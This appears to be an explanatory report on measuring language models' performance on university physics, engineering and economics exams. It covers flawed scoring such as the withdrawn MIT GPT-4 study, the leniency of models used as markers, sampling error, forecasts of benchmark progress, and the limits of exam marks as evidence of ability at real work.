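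There is little direct evidence on whether newer models' scores drop less than older models' when the questions change. Ul Haq and Cabot tested only two models on altered questions, both of them recent. Reid and Galloway conclude that newer models generally do better and are almost flawless on basic introductory physics, but their test had only five questions. Older models did have the problem. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* describes a study of 11 models in which reordering the options on a test like MMLU could change the scores. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* describes a similar problem in school mathematics, where models such as Mixtral 8x22B-Instruct did better on a public set than on newly written problems of the same kind.

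### The perfect score at MIT

The best-known case of a misleading score involved leaked answers, but the marking probably distorted the score more. In June 2023, *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Florin et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4 could solve every question in a test set from MIT's courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. The test set was 288 questions without images, taken from 4,550 questions across 30 courses. GPT-4 scored 90% when asked directly, 93% with solved examples in the prompt, 95% when it also reasoned step by step, and 97% when it also criticised its own answers. Asking it to answer as various experts brought the score to 100%.

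Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, read the paper the day after it appeared and soon doubted its data. *What follows is a critical analysis* describes a test in which GPT-4 had in effect received answers in advance. Their main findings were that ten questions were impossible to solve, some of the solved examples gave away the answers, the program used the recorded correct answer to decide when to try another method, and GPT-4 marked its own work (Wccftech, 2023).

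If a program retries only the questions a model got wrong, the score can't fall. Someone who guesses at random on four-option questions, with five tries at each, will get about 76% of them right at least once (1 − 0.75⁵). The ten unsolvable questions should have made a perfect score impossible.

The first score, 90%, involved no solved examples or retries, so neither can explain it. The students reran that test and began marking the answers with help from outside experts. They found about 58% of the first 96 answers correct and 32% incorrect. AIM's *The Rise of Lame LLM Papers* gives the students' result as 62.5%, which is exactly 60 out of 96 and may include some mostly correct answers. By either figure, GPT-4's marking seems to have added around 30 points, while the leaked answers and retries can account for at most the last 10.

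Some results in the paper's own tables gave reason to doubt the scores. GPT-4 supposedly solved 79% of the question parts that included images, although the public version could not yet see images. It also scored 89% on parts where the answer was an image. Its lowest score by answer type was 81% on multiple choice, where there is little room for generous marking, compared with 91% on open answers. Some image questions may have been solvable from the text, and GPT-4 could have described a drawing or written code for it, but these results still needed an explanation.

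Zhang and colleagues' paper was withdrawn on 24 June after nine days online. The notice mentions only a lack of permission to release the data and a model trained on it. The same day, three MIT professors who co-authored the paper stated that a colleague had posted it without many co-authors' consent and despite warnings about problems. Their statement ended: "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." One of the professors also said that MIT's instructors had not given permission for the use of their course materials, according to iSchools' *News Feature* (2023).

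The paper's conclusion may have been premature rather than absurd. In 2026, MIT's AI committee warned that AI was upending problem sets and take-home exams. According to Entrepreneur's *MIT report says AI can now complete most university assignments*, the committee found that AI can credibly complete most undergraduate assignments. That is a broad judgement rather than a score, and it doesn't make the 2023 result valid.

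### Language models as markers

Automatic marking worked better at EPFL than at MIT. At EPFL, GPT-4's marks for open answers were about 2.75% higher than those of human graders. Open answers made up 38% of the questions, so this bias would raise the overall score by only about one point. Borges and colleagues also used the same marker for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so most of the bias should cancel out in the comparison. Even if the bias had applied only to GPT-4's own answers, it would explain very little of the 13.6-point gain.

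UCL's tests of models as markers show a much larger bias in some early models. Each model marked GPT-4o's physics solutions using the official mark scheme. Donaldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to each model's marks, which can be used to calculate the mark it would typically give a poor or a good solution.

| Marking model | When humans gave 20% | When humans gave 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
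| o1 | 90% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 97% |
| o3-mini-high | 45% | 86% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 28% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 21% | 79% |

A marker like o1 inflates weak models' scores, which hides progress. If an older model's real score were 50% and a newer model's were 90%, o1 would give them about 94% and 98%. Using a different marker for each model could hide even more. If GPT-4o marked the older model's script and Gemini 3.0 Pro marked the newer one's, the scores would be about 90% and 91%, so a real gain of 40 points would appear as a gain of about one.

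GPT-4o wasn't unusually generous when marking its own answers here. Its marks differed from the human ones by 19 points on average, the same as o1's, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's differed by 21. The early models seem to have been lenient markers in general.

Gemini 3.0 Pro's average error was only 7.6 points, but the later models had an easier task in one respect because they marked each solution separately. The early models marked three at once, so their mark for the first could affect their marks for the other two. The newer models therefore can't be credited with all of the improvement. Still, o3-mini-high was much better than the other models that marked in batches, with an average error of 11.3 points.

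Human marks aren't a perfect standard either. In one handwritten solution, the student used 0.16 metres instead of 0.15 for the distance between two plates. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a small slip and gave four marks out of five, while the human marker gave one. Many lecturers would probably agree with the model's mark.

### Prompts, tools and other conditions

A comparison between two models is fair only if both were tested under the same conditions. At EPFL, GPT-4 scored 13.6 points higher than GPT-3.5 when both were scored by majority vote. Against the same GPT-3.5 score, the gain would be 3.7 points using GPT-4's answers to direct questions, and 32.9 if GPT-4 needed only one correct answer out of eight.

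Running code helps a model calculate, but it doesn't mean the model understands a problem better. In *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, Davis and Aaronson (2023) gave GPT-4 a mathematical calculation service and a tool for running code, then tested it on 105 problems they had written. Both tools helped significantly, but GPT-4 often had trouble stating problems in a form the tools could use. In the first Kaiserslautern study, GPT-4 could run code and GPT-3.5 couldn't, so some of the improvement came from the tool.

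Images can even make newer models look worse than older ones. GPT-4 got 93% on the Force Concept Inventory in 2023, but West had replaced the figures with words. In Edinburgh, GPT-4o got 69% and GPT-5.2 got 86%. Reid and Galloway were repeating a test of how well a model handles both text and images, so their models presumably had to read the original figures. The lower scores therefore don't mean that models have become worse at mechanics.

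The amount of reasoning affects scores about as much as some changes of model do. Tufino and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning in their main test because OpenAI's settings let them control its randomness only that way. It scored 73%, which was 12 to 13 points lower than with reasoning. A study that tested an old model with reasoning and a new one without it could easily miss a real improvement.

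Whether a gain from longer reasoning counts as better problem solving depends on what the reader wants to know. For someone asking what a student could get from a chatbot, all of the gain counts. Training also contributes to the gain, not just computing time, since Geißler and colleagues found that a model trained to reason did far better than GPT-4o did with any of the prompts they tried.

Companies also update models without changing their names. Ul Haq and Cabot tested three dated versions of GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024, which scored 76.6%, 75.1% and 75.7% on all the questions. The version then used in ChatGPT scored 77.7%. These four scores are closer to each other than to GPT-5's 84%.

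Results on individual exams can vary much more. The undated and August 2025 versions of GPT-5 differed by only two correct answers overall, but they scored 94.9% and 71.7% on a 40-question exam about testing with generative AI. The two versions of GPT-5 mini had nearly the same gap on that exam, so a fault in how the answers were processed seems more likely than a change in the models.

An earlier apparent decline after an update also turned out to be largely a grading problem. Researchers had reported that GPT-4 solved 26 of 50 programming problems in March 2023 but only 5 in June. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, and the original test counted such answers as failures. A post in *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, gives a corrected figure of 35 for June.

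### How much of a score is luck

Suppose a model scores 80% on 30 independent, equally weighted questions. If the questions are a random sample of everything the exam could have asked, the standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2/30, or 7.3 points. The 95% margin is about twice that, ±14 points, so the model's score over all possible questions could plausibly be from 66% to 94%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

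An exam with unequal marks provides less information than one with the same number of equally weighted questions. UCL's 18 questions are worth between 4 and 17 marks each, which makes them equivalent to about 15 equally weighted questions (the square of the total marks divided by the sum of the squared marks, or 161²/1,729). Partial credit partly makes up for this because it usually makes scores less variable than right-or-wrong marking.

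Running each question many times doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 30 questions. If the model always got the same 24 right and the same six wrong, a hundred runs would give 80% every time but would add no information about how it would do on other questions, so the margin of error would still be ±14 points. Thirty runs would be as good as 900 separate questions, with a margin of ±2.6 points, only if the model had an 80% chance of getting each question right.

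Real models are often closer to the first case. Tufino and colleagues found that when a model got a question wrong, it tended to choose the same wrong option each time. GPT-5.2 consistently got one question wrong because of the word "comoving". It scored 73% on the 630 answers it gave without reasoning. If those answers were independent, the margin of error would be ±3.5 points, but they covered only 21 different questions, so the margin could be as large as ±19.

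Repeated runs still show how well a model does on these particular questions. That is enough to predict its mark on one exam, but not to measure how good it is at physics.

Comparing two models on the same questions ensures that neither gets an easier set. On the Force Concept Inventory, GPT-3.5 got 15 of the 30 items right and GPT-4 got 28. In the case least favourable to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 got right both of the items GPT-4 missed, so GPT-4 did better on 15 items and worse on two. If each of those 17 differences were a coin flip, a result at least that lopsided would happen about once in 425 tries. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for this gain, although the test was small and its questions had been public for decades.

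### The gains that survive

The gain from GPT-4o to the best models of 2025 is well supported. At UCL, people marked the answers, and the models had the same questions and nearly the same instructions. Scores on the full set of 30 questions rose by about 20 points from GPT-4o to o3-mini-high, with a margin of roughly ±8 based on the published standard errors. Leakage could explain the later rise to 99% only if it were extensive, and the newest models did almost as well on new questions. At ETH, the same person marked the chemistry exam both times, and GPT-5-Thinking had less help than GPT-4o. The size of the 13.5-point gain there is less certain because it comes from a single exam.

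GPT-4's 13.6-point gain over GPT-3.5 at EPFL also reflects some real improvement, though leaked questions could account for part of it. With 5,579 questions, the sampling margin is about ±2 points, or somewhat more because questions from the same course are often similar, and both models had the same prompts and marker. Durham's 10.8-point gain is less certain because GPT-4 was marked on three more courses than GPT-3.5.

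o3 took new exams in Kaiserslautern and Maryland, so it can't have memorised the answers. Its Maryland grades were also much higher than GPT-4's, although the exams and classes were different. The 43-point gain on the Force Concept Inventory is too large to be luck, but familiarity with the test may have inflated it.

Most of the score differences between the newest models are too uncertain to show which model is better. At UCL, one different question could have reversed the order of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. GPT-5.5 received too few law grades to establish whether it was better or worse than o3.

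## Forecasts of exam scores compared with results

In spring 2023, lecturers planning the next year's exams could look to the Durham results, in which GPT-3.5 averaged 38.6% and GPT-4 averaged 49.4%. Some examiners published their expectations along with their marks. Professional forecasters were already predicting scores on two benchmarks, and one economics professor had bet money on how AI would do on his own midterms.

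### What the examiners expected

Yeadon and Halliday concluded that universities "should be aware but should not panic", since only the weakest physics students would have gained from handing in GPT-4's answers. They also thought future models might seriously threaten exams. This forecast was right, but they gave no date or score, so it is weak evidence of how well they judged the pace of improvement.

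Their practical advice is easier to check. For the short term, they provisionally suggested multi-part problems, sketches and questions that require reading a graphic. In April 2025, o3 took a thermodynamics exam that included all three and lost only a few marks. For the longer term, they suggested approving an open-book exam only if a modern model scored at most 40% on it. Most students failed the thermodynamics exam, so almost all of them would probably have failed one hard enough to keep o3 to 40%. Their call for more supervised, in-person exams has held up better because it doesn't depend on what models can do.

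In early 2023, the Australian engineering team expected its short-term fixes to last only 12 to 24 months, because GPT-4 and add-ons such as the Wolfram calculation service were about to arrive. When the team repeated its tests a year later, the newer tools had caught up in calculation and research writing, so some of its advice was out of date by the early end of that range.

Loubet and colleagues had been testing models for about a year when o3 took their exam, but its result still astonished them. They wrote that "even only a year ago, none of us would have believed" that a model could solve the exam almost perfectly. In autumn 2024, the best score by any model they tested on advanced problems was 55.2%. All the models in that comparison answered without built-in reasoning, so their scores did not indicate how well a reasoning model would perform.

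### Forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score on several benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with $5,000 in prizes per benchmark. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, a set of competition problems in which the model has to produce the answer itself, without a calculator. The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%.

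Steinhardt (2022) compared the first predictions with the results in *AI Forecasting One Year In*. The forecasters had expected a score of 12.7% on MATH, but the actual score was 50.3%. That was close to their prediction of a little over 50% for 2025, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly high. On MMLU they had expected 57.1%, and the best model scored about 68%.

The MATH result came from Google's Minerva, which was published on the date the forecasts were for. If Google had published it a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The size of the miss was therefore partly due to chance timing, but forecasters who took a jump like Minerva's seriously would have given it more than a very small probability.

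Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be, but this was not the main problem either. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought the limit might explain the miss on MMLU, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without it. Steinhardt had also paid a separate forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026 with no such limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's 2026 forecast.

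Steinhardt then spent an hour with his research group making his own forecasts for June 2023, and published the reasoning in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022). MATH scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month, and at that rate would reach 85.1% in a year. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large early jump. At 60% of the earlier rate, the score would reach 71%. The median forecast on the public forecasting site Metaculus was 74%, and Steinhardt's own median was about a point lower.

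The actual figure was 69.6%. The table shows this and the other forecasts from July 2022 alongside the first round. "Metaculus" and "Hypermind" refer to the median forecast on each site.

| Forecast made | Benchmark and date | Metaculus | Hypermind | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | – | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | – | 57.1% | about 68% |
| July 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | 74% | 64.1% | 69.6% |
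| July 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | about 83% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| July 2022 | MATH, 2025 | 88% | – | 94.8% by January |
| July 2022 | MMLU, 2025 | 93% | – | 93% (o3) |

The 94.8% is the official answer to the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021). The community's final forecast was 95%, but by then the answer was nearly known. The MMLU forecast for 2025 is more impressive because the forecasters made it nearly three years ahead, when the best score was about 68%.

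Hypermind's MMLU forecast for 2023 was too low even given the evidence available at the time. Minerva was much better than the leading model at the science and mathematics questions, and Steinhardt calculated that using the better of the two on each part of the test would already give 74.2%, which was higher than Hypermind's median forecast for a year later.

In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt placed the MATH result at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. He found that he had predicted most of the sources of improvement on MATH but had forgotten that larger models are usually also trained on more data. He notes that two good forecasts are a short track record.

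### The tournament's superforecasters and experts

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included questions about the same two benchmarks. Its 169 participants were either subject experts or "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what later happened.

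| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four misses are probably weaker evidence than they seem, because they all result from faster general progress in language models, and anyone who underestimated that progress would have gotten all four wrong. The participants also expected much cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world had by 2024, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

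The superforecasters' early answers also show how much they relied on the latest score. In the tournament's first stage, before most of them had taken Minerva into account, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva had already scored 50.3%. The experts did better, perhaps only because they had heard of Minerva's result in time.

### Surveys for 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen several years of rapid gains on benchmarks, and their predictions were much more accurate. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to predict the scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025, none of which is a university exam. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the outcomes.

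| Benchmark | Best score, counting o3 | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

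The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents had expected companies not to publicize high scores on a hacking test. The median forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was seven points too high, so the errors were no longer all in the same direction.

These respondents were not typical. They came mostly from AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Such optimism can't be the whole reason they did well in a year of fast progress, because respondents who expected such machines later than 2030 predicted the benchmarks about equally well.

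The successor survey, announced in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, covers a year that isn't over. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, has already scored ten personal predictions for 2026 in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Cotra gave models about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by December, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. If those probabilities were well calibrated, about five successes would be expected by the end of the year. By mid-August models had clearly managed two, and arguably two more. Cotra judged progress to be 30–50% faster than predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. Several AI systems had scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad.

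### Bryan Caplan's economics midterms

The longest-running forecast about university exams is a bet that Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, made with Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI. Caplan had given ChatGPT his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics and graded it a D. He thought at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of their promises and saw no reason to expect this one to be different.

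*AI Bet!* set out the terms of a bet between Caplan and Barnett in January 2023. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choosing, with one attempt at each, and grade its answers as he grades his students'. If at least five get an A or A-, Barnett wins $500. Barnett paid his own $500 stake in advance. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can replace that exam with an earlier one. The bet is cancelled if Tabarrok excludes more than four exams.

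GPT-4 came out less than two months later, and a reader of Caplan's blog gave it the same midterm. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023), GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C in 2023, a B in 2026, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029.

GPT-4 got 20 out of 20 on two questions about what the economists Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg had argued in particular texts, but only 21 out of 40 on the other four true-or-false questions. One of those four was about a government that starts licensing car mechanics without improving the quality of their work. Licensing reduces the supply of mechanics and nothing reduces the demand, so wages must rise. GPT-4's answer, that wages might not rise, got three marks out of ten.

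Caplan wondered whether his blog post about the first attempt had leaked into the training data, so he tried GPT-4 on a midterm for an entirely new course. On 3 April 2023, in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he reported that GPT-4 had got the highest score in the class.

Another economics exam gave the opposite result. Landsburg set nine questions, worth 90 marks, from recent finals in a second-year course at the University of Rochester. ChatGPT scored zero and GPT-4 scored four, according to *GPT-4 Fails Economics*. In spring 2023, someone who had seen only Caplan's results would have greatly overestimated how well GPT-4 could do on Landsburg's exam.

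Caplan did not concede after GPT-4's first A because he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. That estimate is reasonable under the five-out-of-six rule. If a model has a 90% chance of an A on each exam, independently, it gets at least five with probability 6 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1 + 0.9⁶, or 89%. At 80% per exam, Barnett would win only about two times in three. Barnett said in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that GPT-4 might not yet be good enough. The model gets only one attempt at each exam, so he has good reason to wait for a better model.

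The deadline is more than two years away, and neither man appears to have announced a settlement. By March 2024 Caplan had made more than 20 public bets and lost none, according to Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024). He will probably lose this one, since a prediction market listed on the page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put his chance of winning at 7% in early 2025.

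That page is about a different bet, in which Barnett had bet on slow progress. He and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that AI would reach at most one of several milestones by the start of 2026. The milestones included scoring more than 80% on every MMLU task and more than 90% on MATH. Barnett later admitted that he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones, and that past trends suggested they would lose unless progress slowed a lot.

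### Extending the Durham trend

A straight line through the Durham averages for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reaches 100% in July 2024. OpenAI released the two models about 3.5 months apart, and the average rose 10.8 points between them, or 3.1 points a month. At that rate, the remaining 50.6 points would take about 16 months from GPT-4's release.

A straight line would then continue past full marks, which using log-odds avoids. GPT-3.5's score corresponds to log-odds of −0.464 and GPT-4's to −0.024, a rise of about 0.126 a month. At that rate, the log-odds 22 months after GPT-4, in January 2025, would have been −0.024 + 22 × 0.126, or about 2.74, which is a score of 94%.

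Both dates depend heavily on two uncertain averages. The table shows the same calculation for the older and newer Durham papers separately, for averages that are each two points off, and for the EPFL questions, which the same two models answered.

| Scores used | Straight line reaches 100% | Log-odds line reaches 94% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Durham, all papers (38.6% to 49.4%) | 16 months | 22 months |
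| Durham, 2018–2020 (41.6% to 50.8%) | 19 months | 26 months |
| Durham, 2021–2022 (33.6% to 47.5%) | 13 months | 17 months |
| Durham, smaller gain (40.6% to 47.4%) | 27 months | 36 months |
| Durham, larger gain (36.6% to 51.4%) | 11 months | 16 months |
| EPFL (52.2% to 65.8%) | 9 months | 13 months |

An error of two points in each average can move the straight-line date by almost a year and the log-odds date by more than a year. The averages could easily be off by that much, because GPT-4's average covers three more courses than GPT-3.5's.

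The 3.5-month gap is just as doubtful, because it is the time between two product launches, and a company can hold back a finished model or release one early. If the difference between the models represented a year of development, the straight line would reach 100% after 56 months and the log-odds line would reach 94% after 76 months.

The forecasts in this section come from the log-odds line for all the Durham papers. None of the studies above gave those papers to a later model, so the forecasts can only be checked against results on other questions.

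| Model | Months after GPT-4 | Forecast | Scores on other questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 85% | 55% (Kaiserslautern, advanced), 76% (UCL), 78% (ETH chemistry) |
| o1 | 21 | 93% | 88% (UCL) |
| o3 | 25 | 96% | above 90% (Kaiserslautern exam) |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 29 | 97% | 92% (ETH chemistry) |
| GPT-5.1 | 32 | 98% | 99% (UCL, 18 questions) |

The close matches in the later rows are weak evidence for the method, because any forecast that levelled off at a score in the nineties would have matched about as well. GPT-4o's three scores also show that the choice of questions can matter more than the choice of forecast line.

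Kaiserslautern's advanced problems provide the most useful comparison, because GPT-4 scored 47.5% on them, close to its Durham average. The forecast line was far too high for GPT-4o, which gained less than eight points on these problems in 14 months. Eleven months later, o3 scored above 90% on harder questions. The line was about right over the two years, but someone checking it in 2024 would have had good reason to reject it.

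### How predictable the scores have been

MATH allows a fairer test of the log-odds method because the benchmark stayed the same. The best score rose from 6.9% to 50.3% in about 15 months. Continuing that growth in log-odds gives a forecast of 89% for June 2023, 19 points above the actual result of 69.6%. A forecast made in June 2023 from the previous year's slower growth would have been 89% for January 2025, six points below the actual result of 94.8%.

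Exam scores are hard to forecast partly because a record changes only when someone publishes a better result. Steinhardt counted about 1.7 new leading language models and 1.1 major papers on machine mathematics a year. If such papers arrive at random, a year with none is quite possible, and he put the chance of no real progress on MATH by June 2023 at about 12%. These gaps average out over several years, which may be why some of the longer forecasts did no worse than the one-year ones.

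A forecast's accuracy also depends on the test conditions it specifies. The MATH forecasting question excluded calculators and code. A few weeks after the June 2023 deadline, GPT-4 with a tool for running code reached 84.3%, almost exactly the score that Steinhardt's straight-line projection gave for June. Anyone forecasting university exam scores also has to set conditions in advance, such as whether the model can run code, how long it may reason and who marks the answers.

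Across the 38 tournament questions that had been settled, individual forecasters did no better than a program that extended the current trend or one that assumed nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities, for which "no change" is usually right. A forecast of no change in MATH scores would have been badly wrong.

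Extending a trend can also produce a forecast that is too high. After o3's law grades at Maryland in 2025, the obvious forecast was that a model would get A+s on nearly every exam a year later. GPT-5.5 got two A+s, and its examiners called the result "far short of superhuman", according to TaxProf Blog.

### What a saturated exam can't predict

Once a model scores 99% on an exam, the exam can measure almost no further improvement. Forecasts for later models all fall between 99% and 100%, whether progress stops or speeds up.

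Suppose one model would lose one mark in 500 on an undergraduate paper and another would lose one in 5,000. The second is 2.3 units ahead in log-odds, which is more than the combined gain from GPT-4o to o1 and from o1 to o3-mini-high at UCL, but the two would usually get the same score on a 100-mark paper.

Research mathematics shows how much models can improve after their exam scores reach that ceiling. Leading models were already close to full marks on undergraduate physics questions in 2025. In the summer of 2026, AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics within about two months, as Cotra reports on Planned Obsolescence, and formal proof checkers verified the results. In January, Cotra had given AI only about a 20% chance of writing a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science by the end of the year. An exam score of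 99% in late 2025 was compatible both with these results and with no progress on open problems, so forecasting them would have required a test that models were still failing.

### From exam marks to work

Loubet and colleagues make a good case that exam results help show whether a model can do the job. They write new problems each year that require students to combine principles rather than repeat a pattern. They have long treated an A as proof of outstanding ability, and they think it would be inconsistent to drop that standard when a machine gets one. They expect engineers and models to work together in teams soon.

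Revenue gives some supporting evidence from outside exams. The median respondent in AI Digest's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI estimates that a correct one would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion. Customers evidently found more use for the models than even optimistic observers had expected, although revenue also depends on price and marketing and doesn't show which tasks the models did well.

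One argument against inferring engineering ability from exam scores is that exams leave out much of the job. A thermodynamics problem supplies nearly all the necessary facts, has a correct answer and takes half an hour. At work, an engineer may have to identify the problem, get the data from three colleagues and notice a week later that the client has changed the specification. Loubet and colleagues themselves call the step from exams to real engineering "bold" and say that models are certainly better suited to exams. They add that marking o3's answers was straightforward because examiners have established routines for it, and that judging a model's work elsewhere may be much harder.

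An exam mark may also mean less for a model than for a person. A student who gets an A in thermodynamics can almost always keep an appointment and ask when something is unclear, and employers rely on these abilities without testing them. A model can get the same mark without having them.

In making predictions for 2026, Cotra found no clear case of an AI system organising a children's birthday party for 20 from start to finish, even though AI systems were getting full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad. Cotra judged a wedding for 100 guests to be far out of reach. Unreliability and poor judgement do more damage in a long project with many people. Cotra also notes that forecasters choose milestones that are easy to specify, which also tend to be easier for AI systems. University exams have the same bias, since a lecturer must be able to write down the question and mark the answer.

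Even benchmarks built to resemble real work leave out some of its complexity. In 2025, the best model passed the human expert baseline on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. But Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's tasks give quick feedback and mostly come one at a time, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks going on at once.

A low mark is therefore better evidence of how a model will perform at work than a high one. GPT-4's 47.5% on Kaiserslautern's advanced problems was good evidence that an engineer shouldn't rely on it for that kind of calculation. o3's score above 90% shows that it can usually do such calculations when someone has already stated the problem properly. To learn whether o3 can do the rest of an engineer's job, an employer would have to give it some of that work and check the results.
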